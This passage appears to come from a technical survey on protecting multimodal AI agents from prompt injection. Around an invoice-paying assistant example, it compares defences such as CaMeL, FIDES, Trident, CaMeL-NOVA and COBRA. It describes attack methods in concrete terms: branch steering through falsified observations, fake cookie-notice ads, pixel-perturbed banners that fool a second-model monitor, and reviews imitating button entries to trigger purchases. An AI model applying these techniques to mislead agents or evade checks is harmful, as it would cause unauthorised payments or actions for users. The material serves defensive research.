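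*Trident* gives more recent results, comparing its own system with CaMeL and FIDES. Each cell shows the result for GPT-4.1, then for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Where a system can ask the user for approval, the attack figures assume the user approves every request.

| System | AgentDojo tasks completed under attack | AgentDojo attack success | ReplanInject tasks completed under attack | ReplanInject attack success |
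|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 56.9%, 86.8% | 34.1%, 0.0% | 20.2%, 58.9% | 68.1%, 12.9% |
| CaMeL | 46.4%, 50.8% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 9.8%, 8.8% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| FIDES without approvals | 26.8%, 39.1% | 0.1%, 0.0% | 5.1%, 3.3% | 0.1%, 0.0% |
| FIDES with approvals | 46.0%, 83.9% | 3.1%, 0.0% | 36.6%, 75.2% | 6.5%, 6.0% |
| Trident | 64.0%, 82.4% | 0.1%, 0.0% | 54.2%, 64.4% | 4.1%, 3.4% |

CaMeL and FIDES without approvals stopped nearly every attack but completed few tasks in which the next step depends on the content. CaMeL's planner has to write its program before it has access to the request in the email. In 1,215 ReplanInject runs with GPT-4.1, CaMeL finished the task 116 times. In 574 runs, its rules blocked a legitimate call because the call depended on untrusted data, and in 377 the quarantined model failed to extract what the program needed.

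User approvals let FIDES complete many more tasks, but its planner then read free text from untrusted sources in 73% of runs with GPT-4.1 and 90% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. After that, the agent's only protection was the user's attention to each approval request. Trident uses closed types and opaque values to keep such text from the planner. Trident's monitor also blocks any call outside the administrator's rules, even if the user would approve it.

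In the ReplanInject runs, attacks on Trident succeeded only when the user approved a request that displayed the attacker's action. Attacks designed against Trident raised the success rate with GPT-4.1 to 10.0%, but only if the user approved every request. Users would see about one approval request per attacked task, and fewer than one in ten of these requests displayed the attacker's action, so a user could get into the habit of approving them.

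The comparison's setup gives Trident some advantages, because Trident's designers wrote both its rules and the new benchmark, while CaMeL ran with rules written for a different set of tasks. The designers also chose older models because newer ones resist the benchmark's attacks even without a defence. The results are therefore better evidence of the designs' relative strengths than of how often a current agent would fail.

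### The invoice as a form

A developer could give the firm's transcriber the form below. The firm has 50 suppliers on record, and software keeps a list of open orders.

| Field | What the transcriber may enter | What the planner reads |
|---|---|---|
| Is this an invoice? | Yes or no | The answer |
| Supplier | One of the 50, or "none of these" | The choice |
| Payment due | Overdue, this week or later | The choice |
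| Amount | A number up to 5,000 with two decimal places | Whether it matches an open order: yes, no, or no order found |
| Invoice number | Eight digits | Nothing |
| Bank account | Digits in the format of an account number | Nothing |

The amount, invoice number and account are opaque. Ordinary code compares the amount with the order and files the invoice number. It also checks the account against the supplier's record and sends any mismatch to the owner. The output has no field for the line about skipping checks, whether the sender printed it on the page or used a perturbation to make the transcriber produce it.

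The planner can receive 2 × 51 × 3 × 3 = 918 different forms, or just under 10 bits of information. The developer can run the planner on all of them and list the ones that lead to a payment. If the planner read the exact amount in cents, there would be about 153 million forms, too many to test in practice. The planner doesn't need the exact amount to decide whether to pay, so hiding it does little harm.

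The payment tool should take the account from the supplier's record and the amount from the order. If there is no order, the developer can follow an example in *Trident* that allows one payment, up to a cap, to an account in the firm's records. Its monitor refuses, without asking the user, a payment to an account number taken from the email.

An attacker who controls the transcriber can still choose any of the 918 forms. With the right guesses, the attacker could report that a real supplier has sent an overdue invoice matching an open order. The assistant might then pay the correct amount to the correct account for goods that have not arrived.

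## False observations that contain no instruction

Suppose the firm has an open order for $1,900, but the supplier bills it for $2,400. The assistant plans to pay any invoice that matches an open order and send all others to the owner. A perturbation in the photograph makes the transcriber report $1,900. Ordinary code compares that number with the order and finds a match, so the planner makes the payment. The attacker gave the planner no command and only influenced which part of its existing plan it carried out.

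This is branch steering, and closed types don't prevent it, because a false "yes" looks the same to the planner as a true one.

### Control flow and data flow

The assistant preserved control-flow integrity because it took only actions in a plan made from the owner's request. But the false reading led it to make a payment that the owner had authorised only for matching invoices, so data-flow integrity was lost.

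Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* that data-flow integrity can fail even when the agent takes the right branch, for example if it pays a genuine invoice to the wrong account. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard, under which untrusted data must not manipulate even the values that decide between branches. The two standards differ when every branch is acceptable. For example, if a false observation makes an agent use a website's menu instead of its search box, the attacker has manipulated a decision, but the result is still one the user authorised.

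Software that tracks where values come from can easily miss branch steering. If the payment tool takes the account and the amount from the firm's own records, every argument is trustworthy, and the attacker influences only whether the payment happens. Computer scientists call this an implicit flow. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep information between requests, therefore lets a tool run only if its inputs and the conditions that led to the call are both trusted enough. *SPA* also considers false values that an agent stores during one request and acts on during a later one.

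Such a rule forbids a lot of useful work if it is applied strictly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* traces the idea to a 1977 model by Kenneth Biba, in which a program that reads untrusted data loses the authority to approve important actions. Under that model, an assistant that had read the invoice could pay it only if someone trusted approved. The paper describes the field's deepest open problem as tasks in which untrusted data has to trigger an action.

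*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks that contain false data disguised as information from a trusted source, such as the sender's name on an email. Against a GPT-5.2 agent on AgentDojo tasks, injected instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time and false data 49.1%. A detector built to catch prompt injection flagged none of the 108 false-data attacks. Without rules on data, CaMeL reduced their success rate to 25.0%. With its strictest rules, which also track implicit flows, no attack succeeded, but it completed only 36.5% of normal tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent.

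One of these attacks exploited the conversion of web pages to text. Some browser agents turn each page into an outline in which every button has a number. Choi and colleagues wrote a product review that imitated an outline entry and reused the number of the button for buying the product. The model mistook the fake entry for a button that would show more reviews, and when it clicked that number, it bought the product. The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser. It failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker can't predict.

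### A planner that never sees the screen

CaMeL was designed for tools with clear functions, such as sending an email. An agent that operates a computer mostly clicks and types, and the same click can open a tab or confirm a bank transfer, depending on what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to this setting in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, which appeared in January 2026. Their system, CaMeL-NOVA, works as follows:

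1. The planner writes a complete program from the user's request. It never sees the screen, so it includes branches for the situations that it expects the agent to meet.
2. As the program runs, a quarantined vision model describes the screen or reports the position of an element, such as a search box.
3. Another model call compares the description with a condition in the program, such as whether a cookie notice is visible. It answers yes or no, or reports that it can't tell.
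4. Ordinary software uses the answer to pick a branch and carries out the clicks and typing in it.

These programs averaged 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, 5 tool calls and 4 branches for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. About half of the steps were fallbacks that did not run.

Foerster and colleagues report that CaMeL-NOVA keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld, a set of realistic computer tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone completed 109 tasks, with one attempt at each and at most 15 steps. With the same model reading the screen, CaMeL-NOVA completed 62 of those tasks (57%) within five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first.

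The comparison is similar for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model. It completed 60 of 339 automatically scored tasks on its own. With CaMeL-NOVA, it completed 51 on the first attempt and 77 within three. Counting the best of several attempts makes sense on a test machine that can be reset, but not for an assistant that pays bills, because it can't undo a payment and try again.

On a sample of 17 tasks, CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A version based on FIDES, which calls the planner again at every step, used 29.6 times as many.

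### A fake cookie notice and an altered banner

CaMeL-NOVA's planner can't receive an attacker's command, but its program acts on whatever the vision model reports. Foerster and colleagues tested two checks on those reports. In the first, a separate model compares the proposed click with the page's underlying structure, which might reveal, for example, that a supposed login button is inside an advertisement. In the second, a vision model from another company examines the screenshot, the first vision model's answer and the original instruction. If either check finds a problem, the agent stops.

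The first attack used an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. Many websites show these notices, so the planner's programs routinely look for one and dismiss it. The vision model reported the fake notice's position, and the agent clicked it and was taken to the attacker's site. The program repeats this check on every site it expects to visit, so an attacker can also place the fake notice on a later page.

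The page-structure check could recognise the fake cookie notice when the attacker supplied only a picture and a link, because the page still labelled the space as an advertisement. It failed when the advertisement contained its own code, which replaced that label with one for a cookie notice. The second vision model had trouble telling the fake notice from real ones.

| Check | Attacks flagged | False alarms on harmless browser tasks | False alarms on other harmless tasks |
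|---|---|---|---|
| Page structure | 6 of 10, picture advertisements | 3 of 8 | 1 of 9 |
| Second vision model | 5 of 10, advertisements with code | 3 of 8 | 0 of 9 |

In these small samples, even checks designed to catch fake notices in advertisements missed about half of the attacks and interrupted more than a third of ordinary browsing tasks. They also raised token use to 6.57 times that of the undefended agent.

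The second attack altered the pixels of a banner on a medical website. The user wanted a database of natural products. The altered banner made the vision model choose the link to a particular drug and output the explanation that the drug was a natural product. The click landed on a genuine link, so the page's structure looked normal. The explanation passed to the second vision model was reasonable and fitted the instruction, and that model did not flag the click either.

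Checking one model with another often relies on the fact that pixel changes computed for one model may not affect a different one. Here, the attack only had to make the first model's answer plausible, and didn't need to make the second model misread the picture. Two models can therefore agree on a wrong action without both misreading the screen. This was a single demonstration against a vision model with published parameters, so it doesn't show how often such attacks would work.

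### What an attacker can reach through an existing plan

Foerster and colleagues rank attackers' goals by what the agent's plan must already contain. Sending the agent to a malicious site or making its task fail takes one false report about a common element, such as a cookie notice. Transferring money is harder because the plan must already include a transfer, the agent must be logged in, and the attacker must falsify at least two reports consistently, such as those about the recipient field and the confirmation button. Stealing data requires a plan that reads something private and sends something out. The attacker cannot trigger an action that appears nowhere in the plan.

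This ranking is reassuring for an agent that only browses, but less so for the firm's assistant, which makes payments. Its plan always includes a payment, the step an attacker would find hardest to obtain elsewhere, and one false match is enough to release the money.

Zingrillo and colleagues built STEER-Bench to measure branch steering more systematically. It has 101 tasks in nine domains, including bank transfers, warehouse logistics and changes to medication doses. They ran 74 attack configurations against two existing designs, both using UI-TARS-1.5-7B to read the screen. The attacks succeeded 90.5% of the time against a standard agent, which looks at the screen before choosing each action, and 87.8% of the time against CaMeL-NOVA with GPT-5 as its planner.

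Writing the plan in advance therefore did little against these attacks, most of which don't require new actions. CaMeL-NOVA's design should prevent actions outside the plan, yet 89% of the attacks that tried to add one succeeded. The benchmark scores the final outcome, so these attacks may have reached their goals through clicks that the plan already allowed.

### Limits on each branch

Zingrillo and colleagues also propose a defence, COBRA, which attaches limits to every branch before the agent reads anything untrusted:

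1. The planner writes a branching program from the user's request and from descriptions of websites and tools that the user has approved. If it lacks an important value, such as a delivery address, it asks the user.
2. The planner then lists which destinations, operations and values the request permits in each branch.
3. During the run, the vision model reports observations in fixed formats, and ordinary code picks the branch.
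4. Software between the agent and the network compares each outgoing web request or tool call with the current branch's limits, and blocks any that break them.

COBRA checks requests instead of clicks because a request shows what the click will do. In the invoice example, the branch for a match could permit only a payment of $1,900 to the supplier's recorded account, and the other branch only a message to the owner. An outer branch's limits also apply in the branches nested inside it, and a branch's permissions expire when the agent leaves it.

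None of the 199 attack runs on STEER-Bench succeeded against COBRA. It kept 97% of normal task success and wrongly blocked four of the 138 runs without an attack. Zingrillo and colleagues then removed one protection at a time and repeated the attacks each was meant to stop.

| Protection removed | What the attack attempts | Attack runs | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on values | Change a value in an authorised action | 26 | 100% |
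| Limits on destinations | Send an authorised action to the wrong site or operation | 24 | 100% |
| Checks on tool calls | Use a forbidden tool or argument | 15 | 67% |
| Shared limits for web requests and tools | Escape a limit by switching between the two | 72 | 100% |
| Trusted sources for important values | Supply a required value through untrusted content | 33 | 55% |
| Detection of changed descriptions | Alter a site or tool description after approval | 5 | 80% |
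| Separation of planning from the screen | Add an action outside the plan | 9 | 67% |
| Expiry of permissions | Reuse a permission from an earlier branch | 10 | 100% |
| Limits inside nested branches | Break a limit several branches deep | 5 | 80% |

In all, 174 of the 199 attacks succeeded when the relevant protection was missing, so each protection stopped attacks that the others would have let through. Another check or the model's refusal stopped the remaining 25.

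The same researchers designed both COBRA and this benchmark, but COBRA also blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks across four benchmarks by other groups. The other 23 fell outside what it is built to check.

COBRA can restrict an agent more when a site describes its operations well. Without an approved description, it can limit only which sites the agent contacts. On WASP, one of the outside benchmarks, this limit blocked all five attacks that sent requests to another site but none of the 14 that misused the site the user had chosen. With descriptions of each site's operations, COBRA blocked all 19. Few websites publish such descriptions. Zingrillo and colleagues built a tool that drafts them by exploring a site, and its drafts covered every necessary operation for 18 of 25 web tasks.

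COBRA's limits also depend on a model's reading of the user's request. The network checks are ordinary code, but they enforce the limits even when they are wrong. The planner set the right limits in 28 of 30 cases that the researchers annotated by hand. In one of the remaining cases its limits blocked a permitted operation, and in the other they allowed a forbidden one.

### What COBRA does not check

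COBRA doesn't establish whether an observation is true. If the transcriber falsely reports a match, the payment to the supplier's recorded account still satisfies every limit on that branch. If permission to act depends on something that only untrusted content can show, the planner is supposed to ask the user before starting.

The researchers tested such questions on 11 tasks that left out a required value. When a simulated user supplied the value, COBRA completed 10 tasks, and no attack succeeded. When the user told it to rely on a record that the agent would read during the task, COBRA completed none. It stopped safely each time without acting on the untrusted record, which it had no way to verify.

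COBRA also does not count how often an agent performs a permitted operation. If a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, a fallback branch could pay again. The payment tool should therefore record which orders the firm has paid and reject a second payment.

Some important values never appear in a request. An online shop's checkout request may list the items but not the total, so COBRA has to read the total from the screen, where an advertisement or a review can imitate it. COBRA also can't evaluate the meaning of a written comment or detect a harmful effect hidden inside a compromised server.

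Other effects bypass the network checks. A desktop program may write directly to the disk, or an email program may send mail through a protocol that COBRA doesn't inspect. In 30 of the 51 attacks from OS-Harm, another of the outside benchmarks, the harmful action used such a channel. COBRA stopped all 30, but only because the actions weren't in the plan. If a plan already included deleting files under some condition, a false observation could trigger the deletion without going through any network check.

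A developer can examine each branch by assuming that the observation leading to it is false. If the worst result is acceptable, such as an unnecessary message to the owner, the branch needs no further protection. Otherwise, the branch should depend on a source the attacker doesn't control. Before paying an invoice, for example, the assistant could check the warehouse's delivery record or ask the owner to confirm the amount.

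### Whether a boundary must account for deception

Jacob and colleagues do not intend their closed types to stop misleading inputs. They accept that false inputs can harm an agent, but argue that these don't change its task. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, CaMeL's designers also do not aim to stop attacks that only produce misleading text, such as a false summary.

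There is a good case for this narrow scope. A designer can prove that a number within a fixed range leaves no room for a command, but no output format can ensure that the number is correct. False information also deceives people, who sometimes pay forged invoices. If every false statement counted as prompt injection, no designer could claim to prevent it in a system that reads outside content, and the term would no longer refer to a specific flaw that designers can fix.

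OpenAI defines prompt injection more broadly. Its explanation for users includes misleading content on a travel site that gets an agent to recommend the wrong listing. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through deception. The Decoder objects to comparing prompt injection with scams. It argues that scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in models, which can't reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's.

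The objection holds for injected commands but applies less well to false observations. If a planner receives only a yes-or-no answer, the answer can't carry a command, but it can be false, and the planner can still act on it. Some of these deceptions are also technical, since the transcriber reports $1,900 from the altered photograph where a clerk would probably read $2,400.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) takes a middle position. It counts hostile content as a violation if it distorts an agent's judgment, even without an injected instruction. It holds that an agent's decision should depend only on the parts of untrusted data relevant to the task, so an advertisement that poses as a cookie notice should have no influence. But the amount on an invoice is relevant to whether the firm should pay it, so an agent could meet this standard and still act on a forged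 amount.

The narrow definition is useful for prompt injection but too narrow for judging a security boundary. An agent could follow no injected commands and still fail most of STEER-Bench. The developer can't guarantee that suppliers are honest, but a transcriber that misreads an honest invoice is part of the developer's own system, and the developer decides whether a single reading is enough to release money.

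## What the planner loses when it sees only text

A transcriber leaves things out even when it reads an honest invoice correctly. Some omissions don't matter to the task, some make the agent less useful, and some remove signs that the firm should not pay.

### A limit on what text can hold

Suppose that the owner asks whether the firm has already paid an invoice, and the photograph shows a "paid" stamp. If the transcriber leaves out the stamp, the planner can't recover it by reasoning about the text. This follows from the *data-processing inequality*, a basic result in information theory. It states that processing data cannot increase the information the data hold about something else. For a text made from an image, the formula is:

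I(Y; T) ≤ I(Y; X)

Here *Y* is the correct answer to a question, *X* is the image and *T* is the text. I(Y; X) is the *mutual information* between the answer and the image, which is the average number of bits by which seeing the image reduces uncertainty about the answer.

If half of all invoices have the stamp, and whether an invoice has it determines the answer, the image contains 1 bit of information about the answer. A transcriber that reports every stamp passes on all of it. One that reports half the stamps and never invents any passes on about 0.31 bits, and one that ignores stamps passes on none.

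The inequality applies when the text depends on the answer only through the image. A transcriber that also looks up the supplier in a database can produce text with more information about the answer than the image contains. Asking the transcriber further questions changes which information gets through, but all its replies together still can't contain more than the image.

### Why a planner can do better with text

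The inequality limits what a perfect reader could learn. Planners are imperfect readers, so they may make better use of a smaller amount of information in text than a larger amount in pixels.

*Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the same questions as text and as images. In one condition, the model transcribed the image and then answered from the transcript alone. The table shows some of the results.

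| Task | Model | Correct from original text | Correct from image | Correct from own transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% | 94.8% |
| School maths problems | GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 96.5% | 68.2% |
| Questions about Wikipedia pages | GPT-5.2 | 97.5% | 94.0% | 85.5% |
| Questions about scientific papers | GPT-5.2 | 51.9% | 77.3% | Not tested |

Qwen3-VL-8B solved three times as many maths problems from a transcript of the image as from the image itself, although the transcript can't have held more information. Sun and colleagues analysed more than 5,000 errors and concluded that images make models reason less. When they received images, most models skipped the working and wrote answers between 8.6 and 85 times shorter.

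GPT-5.2 already did well from images. Transcription lowered its accuracy on the maths and Wikipedia questions, and raised it by less than 2 percentage points on two sets of science questions. GPT-5.2 also answered questions about scientific papers far better from page images than from text, even though the researchers had removed questions that depended on tables and figures. They suggest this is because the models' training included many real document pages.

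The advantage of text may not last. Sun and colleagues trained two open models on reasoning the models had written themselves, paired with images of the same problems, and accuracy from images rose to match or exceed accuracy from text.

Recognising objects is another weakness. In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) replaced words in exam questions with pictures of the things they name. All 42 models they tested then scored lower, by 19.6 percentage points on average. The drop was much smaller when the pictures showed the written words instead, so most of it came from difficulty recognising the objects. A planner with this weakness could benefit from a better captioner. But the test can't show what captions omit, because the researchers kept only questions that a model could still answer from captions of the pictures.

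### Agents that read the screen as text

Agents also sometimes do better with text. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 135 hospital office tasks, such as requesting an insurer's approval for a treatment. The agents worked in simulated versions of a patient record system, two insurers' websites and a fax service. They generally completed more tasks with a text outline of the page than with screenshots.

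The outline gave every button a fixed name, so an agent could choose one without working out where to click. Bedi and colleagues note that real hospital and insurance systems rarely provide such clean names. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* reports a smaller comparison, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 13 of 104 harmless calendar tasks from the outline alone and 9 of 105 when it also had a screenshot, a difference that could be due to chance.

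These results are weak evidence about captions. The outline comes from the page's code rather than its pixels, so it can hold information that the screenshot lacks, and the data-processing inequality cannot be used to rank the two. In the comparison by Koh and colleagues described earlier, where a transcriber captioned the pictures on each page, agents with screenshots did better.

Many programs also have no usable outline. *OS-Omni* (2026), a test of agents on several operating systems, uses screenshots in its main experiments because outlines can be incomplete or missing. *Tactile* (2026) describes a system that reads the outline where it can and uses OCR or vision elsewhere. Remote desktops, drawing areas, video timelines and buttons with only an icon may need OCR or vision. To use such a program, a text-only planner has to rely on a transcriber's description of the screen.

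*OSWorld-Human* (2025) reports that generating an outline can take a long time in programs with many on-screen elements, such as the LibreOffice office suite. The outline can also add thousands of tokens to the planner's input at every step.

### Position, charts and small details

*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures most directly what captions lose. It has 657 images, with about 50 multiple-choice questions for each. Models captioned the images without access to the questions, and a text-only model, Qwen2.5 72B, answered from the captions. The table shows how many percentage points lower its scores were than those of the captioning models when they answered from the images themselves.

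| Type of image | Loss with GPT-5's captions | Loss with Claude Sonnet 4.5's captions |
|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| Documents | 6.7 | 8.5 |
| Everyday photographs | 11.3 | 19.4 |
| Scenes for robots | 13.8 | 29.1 |

GPT-5 answered nearly 98% of the questions correctly from the images, so the questions were not hard for a model that could see the images. Part of the loss may come from Qwen2.5 72B, which was slightly less accurate than GPT-5 when both answered from the same captions.

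Captions of photographs and documents often missed spatial relationships, fine details and page structure. If a transcriber runs the columns of an invoice table together, it can attach a price to the wrong item even if it copies every word and number correctly.

Lengthening captions from an average of 21 words to 317 raised scores by 33.8 percentage points, but lengthening them further to 471 words added only 0.35 points. The first increase helped most with the structure of documents and the text on product pages, which suggests that the models had detected these details but left them out of short captions. It helped less with robot scenes, where even long captions lacked necessary details. Giving the captioner a list of topics to cover lowered scores by 10.8 points compared with the long captions, partly because models filled in the list like a form instead of describing the image.

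A model's skill at answering questions from images was a poor predictor of how useful its captions were. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a small open model, scored within 1.1 points of each other when they had the images, but scores based on Claude's captions were 17.2 points higher than those based on LLaVA's. Developers should therefore test a transcriber by how well a planner performs with its output.

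Good captions are enough for many reasoning problems. In *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025), a text-only model with eight billion parameters solved more than 75% of a set of visual problems using captions written by stronger vision models.

Charts are difficult for both designs. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026), text-only models answered questions about images by questioning a small vision model. On their own, the two vision models used were right on only about a third of chart questions. The best text-only model reached about 60% by questioning them, and people who could not see the charts reached 86% and 92% the same way. Most of the necessary information could therefore pass through text, but the models were worse than people at asking for it and combining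 the answers.

The researchers selected questions that the vision models answered unreliably and that at least one person had solved without seeing the image. The test therefore leaves out anything that text could not convey.

### Exact characters

A planner can follow the argument of a contract despite a few misread letters, but one wrong digit makes an account number useless. Sun and colleagues had two models transcribe text in a handwriting-style font, and the models got between 0.5% and 1.7% of the characters wrong. If errors were equally common in digits and independent of one another, a 20-digit account number would have a 10% to 29% chance of containing at least one error. Ordinary printed type should be easier to transcribe, though Claude Haiku 4.5 still miscopied some account numbers from clean images in the Pictionary tests.

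Small print adds to the problem. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) compares how models answer questions presented as text and as images. One strong model's accuracy was 3.1 percentage points lower with images overall, but 7.7 lower when the images used 9-point type and 9.2 lower when they used brush-style handwriting. The gap nearly disappeared with large, standard type.

A planner that receives the photograph directly can also misread a number, but unlike a text-only planner, it can look again if the number seems odd. Ordinary code can do some of the checking for a text-only planner by comparing the number with the firm's records or testing its check digits, which many account formats include to reveal copying errors.

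### Tone, emphasis and emotion

Suppose the owner hears about an unexpected $2,400 bill and says sarcastically, "Oh, wonderful, pay them right away." The transcript contains an order to pay, but it omits the speaker's identity and the tone that reversed the meaning.

*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* expresses this loss as the *acoustic surplus*, the information that the sound holds about the right answer minus the information that the transcript holds:

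ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

Here *A* is the sound, *T* the transcript and *Y* the right answer. The surplus is close to zero for a factual question and can be large for one about emotion or sarcasm.

Audio models often make little use of this extra information. In a test of recognising seven emotions in television dialogue, a speech recogniser feeding its transcript to a text model scored 51.8%. Gemini 2.0 Flash, working from the sound, scored 51.9%, and three open audio models scored between 30.2% and 43.6%. On sarcasm, where guessing would score about 50%, the transcript-based system scored 60.0% and Gemini 68.1%. The words alone evidently gave some clues to emotion, and only Gemini's sarcasm result showed a clear benefit from hearing the speaker.

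These models are old, but *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) describes a similar problem in four audio models. Simple classifiers could identify speaking style from activity late in the models' audio encoders with 82% to 85% accuracy, but the models underused that information in their answers. The study attributes the differences between models mainly to their training.

The chain can do better than an audio model on tests where the words matter most. *AzeroS* (2026) reports scores on VoiceBench, a test for voice assistants, for systems built on the same family of language models. The text-only model scored 77.52 when given the questions as text, a chain scored 76.05, and AzeroS, an audio model, scored 72.91. Audio models did better on AIR-Bench, where emotion, tone and speaking style help.

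A firm that uses a chain therefore loses less than the inequality allows, at least with these models. The loss will grow as developers train audio models to use tone. Until then, switching to an audio model would not reliably protect the owner from an agent that takes a sarcastic remark as an order.

### Descriptions in advance and answers to questions

A general caption is written before the planner's needs are known, so it may leave out relevant details. The planner could instead ask for specific details. *QG-CoC* (2025) found that captions written to address the question worked better than general ones on tasks with several images.

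Follow-up questions can help further. In Zhang, Liu and colleagues' *SeeingEye* (2025), a small vision model describes an image for a text-only model, which can request missing details. In one example, the first description included a church but not the animal on a poster there. The vision model then divided the image into a grid, examined the part with the poster and identified a dove.

On MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions with images, SeeingEye answered 34.2% correctly with one round of description, 36.8% with two and 44.6% with three. The vision model knew the exam question from the start, so the gain came from the extra rounds and not from replacing a general caption with one tailored to the question. On the easier MMMU test, the researchers compared SeeingEye with a much larger vision model, counting the best of three runs for the larger model. SeeingEye cost slightly less,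 at about 1.2 cents per question, and had almost the same accuracy.

Questioning the transcriber helps most when the transcriber is unreliable. Nguyen and colleagues ran a small trial in which Qwen3.5-122B, which could not see the images, questioned Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. On chart questions, accuracy rose from 37.8% when Gemini answered alone to 68.6% when Qwen questioned it. On questions about images from different cultures, Gemini alone was right 85.2% of the time, and accuracy fell to 81.0% with Qwen's questioning.

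The choice of questions also matters. People in this study almost always asked for a broad description before asking about details. The weakest model the researchers examined closely often skipped the broad description, settled on an answer early and asked the vision model to confirm it.

A broad description of an image, recording or file tells the planner what to ask about, but it is free text and can carry an instruction. If the planner receives only closed types, it has to know in advance which details might matter. The developer can partly make up for this by writing a checklist of such details before the agent reads anything untrusted.

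### What questions recover from the invoice

Suppose that the planner has the form described earlier, with 918 possible combinations of answers. It reports an overdue invoice from a known supplier that matches an open order. The developer adds three questions:

| Question | Allowed answers | What the form missed |
|---|---|---|
| What stamp is on the page? | None, paid, received, disputed or other | A faint "paid" stamp in a corner |
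| Has someone changed the total by hand? | Yes, no or can't tell | A pen correction from $2,400 to $1,900 |
| Does the total include delivery? | Yes, no or not stated | A line of small print below the table |

Any of these answers could change what the assistant should do. For example, a "paid" stamp is a good reason to send the invoice to the owner.

The questions require three more calls to the transcriber. At two seconds each, the calls would add six seconds if the planner sent them one at a time, or about two if the software sent them together. Nguyen and colleagues had the vision model answer each question five times and told the planner how many of the answers agreed. Doing the same here would take fifteen calls instead of three.

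Agreement between repeated answers is some evidence of the transcriber's confidence, and the planners in that study often did better when they had it. Agreement is weaker evidence when there is an attacker, because an altered photograph may produce the same false answer every time. Even without an attack, the vision model in one of the study's examples gave the same wrong answer in four of five attempts.

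The extra answers also let more information through. Their 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 combinations raise the number of possible forms from 918 to 41,310, or from just under 10 bits to about 15. That is still too few bits to hold a sentence, but testing the planner on every form would take 45 times as many tests. Free-text answers could again contain an instruction.

### Losses that harm security

Most omissions from a caption only make the agent less useful. An omission harms security when the missing detail would have shown that the agent should not take an action.

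A forged invoice may have an account number in a slightly different typeface, a pale rectangle where someone covered the original, or a blurred copy of the supplier's logo. A transcriber that copies only the words and numbers omits all of these signs. If the forged and genuine invoices differ only in appearance, their transcripts are identical, and by the data-processing inequality no later check on the text alone can tell them apart. Extracting plain text from a PDF removes similar evidence (see the section on documents).

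Converting speech and screens to text causes similar losses. A transcript leaves out the odd sounds that might reveal a cloned voice, and the strain in the voice of someone acting under threat. A description of a web page may mention a cookie notice but omit the frame that marks it as an advertisement.

Giving the planner the photograph would restore this evidence, but it would also reopen the direct route for an attack, and the planner might not notice the forgery anyway. A safer design has a separate model examine the original for signs of tampering and return only "signs found", "none found" or "can't tell". Code then sends the invoice to the owner unless the answer is "none found". An attacker may be able to fool this model too, so "none found" should never be enough to authorise a payment without the other checks.

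### Tasks that each level of restriction allows

How much the planner can do depends on whether it must understand the content, choose between known options, or only pass the content on. The table applies this to the levels described earlier.

| Planner's input | Leaves enough for | Too little for |
|---|---|---|
| Free caption or transcript | Summarising a meeting, comparing contracts, answering questions about a product | Detecting a forgery, judging tone, precise work with positions |
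| Cleaned text | Most of the same tasks | Following a repair manual, if the cleaner removes genuine instructions |
| Form with text fields | Filing, searching and drafting routine replies | Using details for which the form has no field |
| Closed types | Sorting mail, choosing a meeting time, ranking products, matching an invoice to an order | Working out an unfamiliar problem from a prose account |
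| Opaque values | Forwarding a message, storing a document, copying a reference code | Any decision that depends on the content |
| Nothing | Paying a sum already recorded for an order | Anything that only the file can show |

The results for closed types fit this pattern. Jacob and colleagues' shopping and scheduling agents lost no measurable task success because they needed only a few scores or time slots, but their bug-fixing agent fixed far fewer bugs.

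It is harder to judge whether restricted output suits computer use, because the agent must choose between known actions but often can't predict what the screen will show. CaMeL-NOVA, whose planner never sees the screen, completed far fewer tasks on its first attempt than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did alone. Restricted output works much better for a program whose screens the developer knows in advance, such as the firm's own payment system, than for an unfamiliar website.
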